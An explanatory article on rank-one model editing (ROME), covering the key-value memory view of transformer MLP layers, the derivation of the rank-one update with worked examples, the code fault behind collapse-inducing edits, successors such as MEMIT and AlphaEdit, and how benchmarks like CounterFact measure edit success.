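# ROME (rank-one model editing) and the view of MLP layers as key-value memories

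## What does it mean to call an MLP layer a key-value memory?

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it more as an experiment than as a practical tool. If a small, calculated change to one matrix can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, that is some evidence about how the model stored its real location, Seattle. The calculation relies on an older idea that MLP layers work like a memory, in which a key is used to look up a value.

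Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so it must come from the model's weights. Researchers write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o), where s is the subject (Space Needle), r is the relation (is located in) and o is the object (Seattle).

GPT models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of blocks then updates that vector, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). Both layers add their output to the running vector, which has the name residual stream. For token i at block l:

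h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

The attention output a_i carries information from earlier tokens, while the MLP output m_i depends only on the vector at position i. After the last block, the model uses the final token's vector to score every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

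Inside the MLP layer there are two matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

m = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

Here x is the normalized residual vector. W_fc expands it, usually to four times its length, and each entry of the expanded vector is one hidden neuron. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero. Finally, W_proj brings the result back to the original length.

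### One neuron, one memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and that few people had asked what they do. Leaving out the bias terms, they wrote the layer as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

K is W_fc under another name, and V is W_proj transposed. Row i of K is a vector as long as x, and its dot product with x measures how well the input matches it. The nonlinearity f turns the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds row i of V to its output in that proportion. The two rows belong to the same hidden neuron, and together they make one memory cell. Beside this formula they put another:

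MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

This is the memory network from *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015), which was built to answer questions. Its memories were the sentences of a short story, such as "Sam drops the apple", which it read in again for each question. An MLP layer's keys and values, by contrast, are trained weights that stay the same for every input. The similarity is therefore in the arithmetic of retrieval and doesn't extend to what the memory cells contain.

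Because an MLP layer has no softmax, it can activate no cells or hundreds at once, and activating one doesn't reduce the weight of another. Suppose three cells match an input with scores 2, 1 and −1. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, giving about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0. If all three scores were negative, a softmax memory would still return a weighted average of its values, but the ReLU layer would return nothing.

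The inventors of the transformer had made this observation before Geva and colleagues, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar and different co-authors had even removed the MLP layers and given attention a fixed set of trained key-value vectors instead. Geva and colleagues contributed a study of what the cells of an ordinary model respond to.

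### What the cells respond to, and what they predict

Their model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer had 4,096 cells, for a total of 65,536. They chose ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all, ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model, and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a key's 25 prefixes.

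The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that breaks off in the middle of a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. Consistent with this, a mechanical check on 1,600 keys found that deleting the last token of a prefix weakened the response less in the upper layers. However, a pattern had to appear in only three of a key's 25 prefixes to count, which is a low bar, and only one person annotated each key.

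To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues assumed that each one could be treated as a finished residual vector. They multiplied it by the model's output matrix and compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the agreement rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary.

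That is thousands of times better than chance, but more than 96% of cells still have no match. Chance here means a uniform guess over some 270,000 tokens, which is a weak baseline because a few common words make up much of any running text. Shuffling the values among the keys would have been a harder comparison. The near-zero agreement in the lower layers may mean that their cells don't predict tokens, or only that this way of reading them fails there. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" calls the assumption that all layers share one space naive.

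Most of a layer's predictions also come from a mixture of cells rather than a single one. On 4,000 fresh prefixes, between 10% and 50% of a layer's cells were active at a time. In every layer, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its cells in at least 68% of cases. When some cell did agree with its layer, the predicted token was a stop word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%, so individual cells may store very common continuations.

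These findings are about predicting the next token. The study found cells that fire on television text, but it did not test facts about named entities, such as whether a cell that fires on "Space Needle" pushes the model towards "Seattle". In their survey of earlier work, Meng and colleagues describe the study as finding memories of entities and their properties in a masked language model, which fills in blanks. But the study examined a left-to-right model, and the patterns it found were phrases and topics.

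### A matrix that stores pairs

ROME takes its mathematics from the linear associative memory, a way of using a plain matrix as a memory that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, used it to edit image generators, for instance so that every church tower was drawn with a tree for a top.

To store keys k₁, k₂, … with values v₁, v₂, …, add up one rank-one matrix per pair:

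W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + …. If the keys have length one and are orthogonal, every term but the first is zero and the result is exactly v₁. Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), with v₁ = (1, 0) standing for Seattle and v₂ = (0, 1) for Paris. Then Wk₁ is (1, 0), the vector for Seattle.

Suppose instead that the keys overlap, with k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). This key still has length one, but k₁·k₂ is now 0.6, so the same recipe gives Wk₁ = (1, 0.6). The answer about Seattle now includes 0.6 times the vector for Paris. This effect is called interference, and a model will have a lot of it if its keys for related subjects are similar.

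Kohonen's remedy was to stop adding up pairs and choose the W with the smallest total squared error. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The aim is to minimize ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0, or

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

With the two overlapping keys, the solution has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). This matrix subtracts the overlap, so it returns both values exactly.

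Exact recall ends when there are more keys than dimensions. Add a third key, k₃ = (0, 1), which should also return Paris. No 2×2 matrix satisfies all three pairs. The least-squares solution has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (0.06, 1.08), and it returns:

| Key | Wanted | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (1, 0) | (0.82, 0.06) |
| k₂ | (0, 1) | (0.30, 0.90) |
| k₃ | (0, 1) | (−0.24, 1.08) |

None of the answers is exact, but each is closer to the right city than to the wrong one. That can be enough for a language model, which only has to rank the right token first.

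Meng and colleagues treat W_proj as such a matrix. The key is the whole vector of hidden activations that enters it, and the value is the whole output vector. They note that this differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention layers.

The computation is the same in both views, since multiplying W_proj by a vector of activations adds up the columns of W_proj, each weighted by its activation. The views differ in what they count as one memory. In the per-neuron view, a key is a row of W_fc, fixed by training, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 memories. In ROME's view, a key is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations, and it exists only while the model reads some text. The number of memories has no fixed limit because directions can overlap, though the overlap causes some error. The two views would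 coincide if each subject activated exactly one neuron, but 10% to 50% of the neurons are active at once.

If each neuron stores one memory, then editing a memory means finding its neuron and rewriting that neuron's column, which is roughly what the "knowledge neurons" method does. ROME instead spreads its change over all the columns, in a pattern that the key determines.

The derivation also assumes that the trained W_proj already satisfies the least-squares condition for some set of old keys and values. Training never minimized the least-squares error, but the assumption is weak, because any matrix satisfies the condition if each key's value is defined as the matrix's current output for that key. Satisfying the condition is therefore not evidence that the values are facts.

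### What trained layers do, and what a layer could store

The per-neuron reading is still in use. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) breaks the MLP layer down into neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) assesses this reading by comparing plain memory cells with the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many, in the hope that each direction has one clear meaning.

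In one of their tests a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire on new text. The scores for the middle layers of two models were:

| Model | Memory cells | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The cells score close to the autoencoders, in line with the title. But an untrained network scores close to the cells, so most of the score can't reflect anything the model learned. One author also inspected 50 features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing their origin, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the cells and 35 of the autoencoder features. This is far from a pattern in every key, although the models and the standards for what counts as a pattern differ. Being "nearly as interpretable as sparse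 autoencoders" therefore seems to be a weaker claim than it first sounds.

Other researchers have built MLP layers that store facts by design. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) prove that three hidden neurons per subject-answer pair are enough to store the facts, assuming that all token vectors are orthogonal, the nonlinearity squares its input, and each relation matches subjects to answers one to one. One neuron detects the subject together with any relation that links it to the answer, then outputs the answer. Given a subject and a relation, the neuron for the right pair matches both and adds 2² = 4 to its answer's score. A neuron that matches only one of them adds 1, and no wrong answer scores more than 2 in total. The other two neurons handle reverse questions, such as which subject goes with a given relation and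 answer.

This is close to a literal version of the per-neuron view, and it needs three million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller layer that stores F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F. No design can reduce this by more than a constant factor, because picking one of F answers takes log F bits and a parameter holds a limited number of bits. In the smaller layer, facts share neurons, but the interference between them is small enough that the right answer still scores highest. Inside a transformer, it has to score highest by some margin, because the key that arrives from attention is noisy.

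Capacity gives an indirect argument against one neuron per fact. In the WikiText model, one cell uses 2,048 parameters. Under the F log F rule, storing 65,536 facts takes about 16 parameters per fact, times a constant. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which the storage of trained language models grew at this optimal rate. If so, those models probably spread their facts over shared neurons, which favors ROME's view. This is an inference from how storage scales, and none of these studies confirmed it by looking inside a pretrained model. The paper's own analysis covers only constructed layers in one-layer transformers.

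But they also prove that any MLP layer whose hidden activations have an invertible covariance matrix is exactly equal to an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs, once a correction by that covariance removes the overlap between keys. The theorem holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so any layer that meets this condition can be called a key-value memory. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced ROME, makes a more specific claim that could be false. It proposes that in a trained model the key represents a subject and the value represents the model's stored information about that subject, and it tests this by writing in a new value.

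## How does ROME write a new fact into one weight matrix?

In ROME's code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, an edit request consists of a prompt with a gap for the subject, the subject itself and the new object, for example "{} plays the sport of", "LeBron James" and "football". The user doesn't need to supply rewordings of the prompt or a list of facts to protect. ROME turns the request into one key, k*, and one value, v*, then changes W_proj so that it returns v* for k*. On GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the whole edit took Meng and colleagues about two seconds on one graphics card.

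### From a request to a key and a value

The first step is to choose which layer to edit and which token to read the key from. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits W_proj in layer 18 of 48 and reads the key at the subject's last token, which for the Space Needle is the end of "Needle". Both choices come from causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in the input and then restores internal states to find which ones recover the right answer. A key at this layer has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600, so W_proj holds about 10 million weights.

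ROME then needs a summary of the keys the layer normally receives. Meng and colleagues ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model, collected 100,000 key vectors k, and averaged the products kkᵀ to get C, the uncentered covariance of the keys. They included every kind of token, not only names, so C reflects the layer's ordinary use rather than a set of facts. ROME uses the same C for every edit to that layer. The insertion formula requires the inverse of C, which exists only if the sample contains 6,400 linearly independent keys.

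The third step is to compute the key k*. ROME runs text ending in the subject through the model and records the hidden activations that enter W_proj at the last subject token. These depend somewhat on what comes before the subject, so ROME averages them over random prefixes generated by the model itself. The paper's main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The number seems to matter little, since the combined test score was 89.2 out of 100 with either 20 or 60 prefixes, and 86.1 with none.

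This key doesn't depend on the relation. In a GPT model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "Needle" are the same in "The Space Needle is located in the city of" as in "The Space Needle has a height of". The value therefore has to encode the new city, along with whatever else the later layers use from that position.

No formula gives v*. In the fourth step, ROME replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a free vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent, while all the model's weights stay fixed. The loss, with its first term averaged over the prefixes, is

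−log P(o* given the prompt) + λ · KL

The first term falls as the model gives "Paris" a higher probability. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with those of the unchanged model. This penalty is meant to prevent essence drift, an unwanted change in what kind of thing the model treats the subject as. In the appendix, λ is 100 and the optimization runs for at most 20 steps, stopping early if the loss reaches 0.05. If the penalty were zero, a loss of 0.05 would mean a probability of about 95% for "Paris".

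One short prompt can't prevent every kind of drift. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one of its continuations described the game "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

### Inserting the pair

Only the fifth step, the insertion, has an exact formula. Bau and colleagues derived this rank-one formula in 2020 for image generators. The layers they edited also contained nonlinear parts, so they took the direction of the change from the formula and found its size by optimization. W_proj is a plain matrix, so Meng and colleagues could calculate both from the formula.

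As a least-squares memory for old keys K and old values V, the original matrix W satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new matrix should keep the squared error on those old pairs as small as possible while returning v* for k* exactly:

minimize ½‖W_new K − V‖² subject to W_new k* = v*

A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a problem without a separate constraint. The constraint has one equation for each entry of v*, so the multiplier is a vector, L:

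½‖W_new K − V‖² − Lᵀ(W_new k* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W_new to zero gives

W_new KKᵀ = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ

Now subtract the condition that the old matrix satisfies. VKᵀ cancels, and with C written for KKᵀ this leaves

(W_new − W)C = L(k*)ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying on the right by its inverse gives

W_new = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The change is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one update. Putting it into the constraint W_new k* = v* determines L:

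L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the target value and the value W currently returns, and the denominator is a single number. V no longer appears, so ROME can compute the edit without knowing which values the layer has stored. The measured C can be an average rather than a sum because a constant factor in C cancels between L and C⁻¹k*.

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so that it maps every key to itself, and let C = diag(4, 1), as if the old keys were four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). The edit should change W so that it maps k* = (1, 1) to v* = (1, 3).

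1. C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1).
2. The denominator is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
3. v* − Wk* = (0, 2), so L = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. W_new has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

Replacing C with the identity matrix would treat both directions as equally common. The edit would still succeed, but with different side effects:

| Key | Before the edit | After, with C = diag(4, 1) | After, with C = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
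| (1, 1), edited | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

With the measured C, the output for the common key changes less, and the output for the rare key changes more, than when C is the identity. The total squared error over the five old keys falls from 5 to 3.2. C therefore protects the directions that the model uses most, but only on average, so a key that rarely occurs in Wikipedia text gets little protection.

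### Why some single edits broke the model

In early 2024, researchers reported that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described such "disabling edits" in long series of edits. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for them by testing each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They took the edits from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues had compiled for testing, and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 1,000.

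Individual edits caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The edited facts look harmless. For example, one edit made IBM the creator of Minecraft, and another made Canada part of FIFA. In the two GPT models, the subjects were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt. Fewer than 0.4% of edits failed in this way, so these failures would hardly affect an average over the whole test set.

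Two groups independently traced the fault to the released code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The derivation uses one key throughout. The code used the averaged key k* in some places and the key of the bare prompt, without a prefix, in others. If u is the bare key, the code computed

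W_new = W + (v* − Wu)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀu)

The denominator is always positive with a single key, but it can come arbitrarily close to zero with two different keys. Suppose the bare key in the example is u = (1, −0.2). The denominator is then 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 instead of 1.25. The numerator also grows, from (0, 2) to (0, 3.2), so L becomes (0, 64) and the update is 40 times larger. The common key (1, 0) now returns (1, 16).

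The bare key still returns exactly (1, 3) because the faulty formula satisfies the constraint for u instead of k*. This edit would therefore pass a test that uses only the original question.

Measurements on GPT-2 XL fit this account. The denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.60 in 1,000 normal cases, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. Perplexity was about 69 before editing and reached 26,085 in the worst collapse case. Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity at or below 71 in the same cases.

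The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, and Yang and colleagues found that its activations differ sharply from those of later tokens. When a one-token subject opens the prompt, the key computed without a prefix is a first-token key, while those computed with a prefix are not. The anomaly disappeared when random text was placed before the problem prompts, and it was also absent from T5's encoder, where every token can draw on all the others.

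Llama 2 normally avoids the problem because its tokenizer adds a special token at the start, and it collapsed in such cases once the researchers removed that token. Its own 21 collapse cases instead involved subjects that end in a period, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

The repair is to use the averaged key everywhere. The two groups named this version r-ROME and C-ROME. Gupta and colleagues also tried p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. They made 5,000 edits to the same copy of GPT-J, one after another, and measured:

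| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three. The repair raised it by a large amount in the long series of edits, where one disabling edit can spoil the results of all the others. For single edits the repair made much less difference, raising the score from 89.3 to 92.2 on GPT-J and leaving it almost unchanged on GPT-2 XL.

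Even with the repair, specificity fell from 80.6 after single edits to 59.5 after 5,000 edits. Guessing between the old and new objects would score 50. Performance on other language tasks also declined with many edits, which Gupta and colleagues call an inherent limitation of ROME.

The facts that used to cause collapse are still hard to edit. C-ROME's efficacy on them in GPT-2 XL was only 5.2%, because it writes the new value at the averaged key, while the test prompt produces the bare key, which is far away. Similarly, in the example, u returns (1, −0.12) after the correct update, hardly different from the original (1, −0.2). Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization reached only 16.9%. This confirms the diagnosis more than it solves the problem, since people don't normally put random words before a question.

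### Many edits at once

ROME's formula has no memory of earlier edits. C comes from ordinary text run through the original model, so nothing in it protects a fact that ROME inserted a moment ago. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, avoids this by inserting many facts together. It replaces the exact constraint with a second least-squares term:

minimize λ‖W_new K − WK‖² + ‖W_new K_E − V_E‖²

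The columns of K_E and V_E are the keys and values of all the new facts, and λ sets how strongly MEMIT preserves the old outputs. For a single fact, MEMIT's solution is ROME's with λ added to the denominator. With λ = 1, the key (1, 1) in the example would return about (1, 2.1) instead of (1, 3). As λ shrinks to zero, the result approaches ROME's.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, as a separate step. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, restricting both to one layer and one fact. ROME scored 89.6 and MEMIT scored 89.5. The paper also introduced EMMET, which keeps ROME's exact constraint and performs about as well as MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000 facts. Relaxing the constraint is therefore convenient for large batches but not essential.

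Sequential edits are harder, and most recent work concerns them. AlphaEdit, a widely used successor, restricts each update to the null space of a sample of preserved keys, meaning the directions those keys don't use. In principle this leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, but *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the null space is only approximate, so part of each edit still affects them. The choice of sample also matters. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with a covariance computed from Wikipedia text reduced the Qwen3 model's scores on school mathematics and programming to near zero, while a different covariance kept them near their original level.

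Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that AlphaEdit had an efficacy of about 99% after 2,000 edits on three models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. After 5,000 edits, efficacy fell below 50% on all three. On GPT-J it returned to 98% after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The edited models also produced incoherent text even where efficacy was high, though a fault in the released code may be partly responsible. Mixing subject areas causes further difficulty. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, edited Llama 3 8B in five domains in turn. AlphaEdit then had a generalization score of 0.24 on factual questions, versus 0.80 for their own method.

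When there are many facts to edit, editing them jointly works much better than editing them sequentially. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Llama 3 8B in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. They prove an upper bound on the size of the edited weights that grows linearly with the number of edits for methods like ROME, which ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods that protect earlier keys. They also derive a sequential update that adds each new key to a running version of C and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same matrix as one joint edit.

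## How is an edit tested, and what do the tests miss?

A good edit changes the model's answer to the prompt used to make the edit, carries over to rewordings of that prompt, and leaves other facts unchanged. Researchers call these properties efficacy, generalization and specificity. Specificity is the hardest to test because nobody can check every other fact in a model.

When ROME appeared in 2022, a common test was zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions with true answers. One record contains a question about when the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service, a reworded version of that question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, which tests specificity. Meng and colleagues ran 10,000 such records on GPT-2 XL, and the specificity scores hardly distinguished one editor from another. The unedited model scored 24.2, and every editor scored between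 23.2 and 24.9. The unrelated questions are drawn at random from a huge range of subjects, so they rarely cover the facts that an edit about one tank is most likely to damage, which are facts about other tanks. The unedited model's low score also left little room for an edit to reduce it.

### One record from CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make this damage visible. Its facts are all false, so a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. The starting point was ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written prompts for each relation. They replaced each correct object with a different one that ParaRel lists for the same relation. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

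| Part of the record | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 1 | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Paraphrase prompts | 2 | "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighborhood prompts | 10 | "TRT Avaz is based in" |
| Generation prompts | 10 | "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

The neighborhood prompts test specificity. Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the original object, in this case other organizations in Ankara. They expected the model to represent these subjects similarly to the edited one, so that the edit would be most likely to affect them too.

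The record also shows a weakness in the test's design, because some neighbors' names hint at the answer. One neighbor is the football club MKE Ankaragücü, whose name contains "Ankara", and two others have "Turkish" in their names. A model that had stored no facts about these organizations could still assign a higher probability to Ankara than to Glasgow.

### From probabilities to a score

Three scores compare the probabilities of the new object o* and the original object o^c after the edit:

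- The efficacy score is the share of edit prompts for which P[o*] > P[o^c].
- The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score is the share of neighborhood prompts for which P[o^c] > P[o*].

Each has a magnitude version, which is the average difference between the two probabilities instead of the share of wins.

Two further measures, fluency and consistency, apply to longer text that the model writes from the generation prompts. Fluency is a weighted average of two entropies, one for word pairs and one for word triples. The entropy for pairs is −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is the relative frequency of pair k in the text. It is 0 for a text that repeats a single pair and 3 for one with eight equally common pairs. Fluency detects repetition but not nonsense. Consistency measures how similar the text's vocabulary is to that of Wikipedia articles about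 subjects for which the new object is true, such as organizations that are in Glasgow. It is the cosine similarity of their word counts, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores. For ROME on GPT-2 XL it is

3 / (1/100.0 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 89.2

The ordinary average would be 90.6, so the choice of average makes little difference here, but it matters when one score is very low. MEND is an editor that uses a second network, trained in advance, to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100.0, 97.0 and 5.5, which gives an ordinary average of 67.5 but a harmonic mean of 14.9.

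### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means gradient descent on the W_proj matrix of one layer, and the constrained version also limits how much each weight can change. MEND is the standard version, which was not trained on CounterFact.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
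| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning loses only one point of specificity on zsRE but almost 38 on CounterFact, so CounterFact is the more sensitive test. Constrained fine-tuning preserves the model's answers about neighboring subjects but often fails when the prompt for the edited fact is reworded. ROME does well on both, and its neighborhood score of 75.4 is close to the unedited model's 78.1.

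Fifteen volunteers also ranked texts written after 50 of the edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning. For example, after an edit that made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, the ROME model wrote that he lacked a good fastball. But the volunteers were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME's text as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores didn't show this difference, as they were nearly equal at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

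*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) compared ROME with an unedited model on longer passages. Human raters rated the unedited model higher in almost every respect except consistency with the edit and staying on topic.

### Beating one other answer

CounterFact's main scores compare the probabilities of only two objects, the new one and the original. Suppose an edit changes "Ankara" to "Glasgow", and the model then gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2%, "Ankara" 1% and "Istanbul" 30%. The edit passes because "Glasgow" is more likely than "Ankara", although the model would answer "Istanbul".

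On the edit prompts, ROME's new object led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points in probability (the magnitude score), so it was the model's answer. The average lead on paraphrases was 62.7 points. On neighborhood prompts, however, the correct object led by only 5.0 points before editing and 4.2 after. GPT-2 XL probably gave neither object much probability on many of these prompts, so a pass doesn't show that the model could recall the fact or that the edit preserved it.

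Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the two-way comparison is too lenient a test of specificity, because a model's predictions can change a great deal without the new object becoming more probable than the old one. They recommend comparing the model's full set of predictions before and after the edit. This comparison requires no reference answer.

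Other tests overestimate success by giving away part of the answer. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that would not have started with "Massachusetts" can still get credit for the rest. Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 8B this way on zsRE's specificity questions. It scored 37.6% where its own answer disagreed with the reference, only slightly below the 40.6% it scored where the two agreed. Testers also often cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors.

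Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They let the edited model write its own answer and had another language model judge it. They used r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, on single edits to Llama 2 7B:

| Test | With the aids | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edit prompt | 99.6% | 83.6% |
| CounterFact, reworded prompt | 45.2% | 42.0% |
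| Real questions the model had got wrong | 95.5% | 58.5% |

The result on reworded prompts is the most striking, because the 2022 paraphrase score was 96.4. The models are different, but part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since ranking a new answer above the old one is easier than producing it. ROME still did better than most of the other editors. The average across six editors on the real questions was 38.5%.

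### Side effects around the edited subject

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) noticed that mentioning it can change the model's answers about unrelated subjects. After they used ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre made the model continue "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

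Their benchmark, CounterFact+, places the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, a prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right answer is still French. The neighborhood scores on GPT-2 XL, written as fractions, were:

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.52 |
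| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |

ROME's fall of 62 points overstates the damage from editing, since the unedited model also loses 26 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. It is fairer to compare ROME with the unedited model on the same prompts. ROME is 38 points behind on these prompts, compared with 2 points on the original test. Constrained fine-tuning is only 14 points behind, so it now does better than ROME, after doing worse on the original test.

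Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions. Since both models receive the same prompt, the tendency to repeat recent words affects this measure less. On the original prompts, ROME changed the predictions about a fifth as much as constrained fine-tuning did. With the edited statement added before each prompt, it changed them more than three times as much.

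This is unsurprising because ROME uses the same key for a subject whatever the relation. The edited layer therefore returns roughly the same new vector wherever the Louvre comes up, and attention can carry that vector to later words. If this explanation is right, an edit should damage other facts about the edited subject more than facts about its neighbors.

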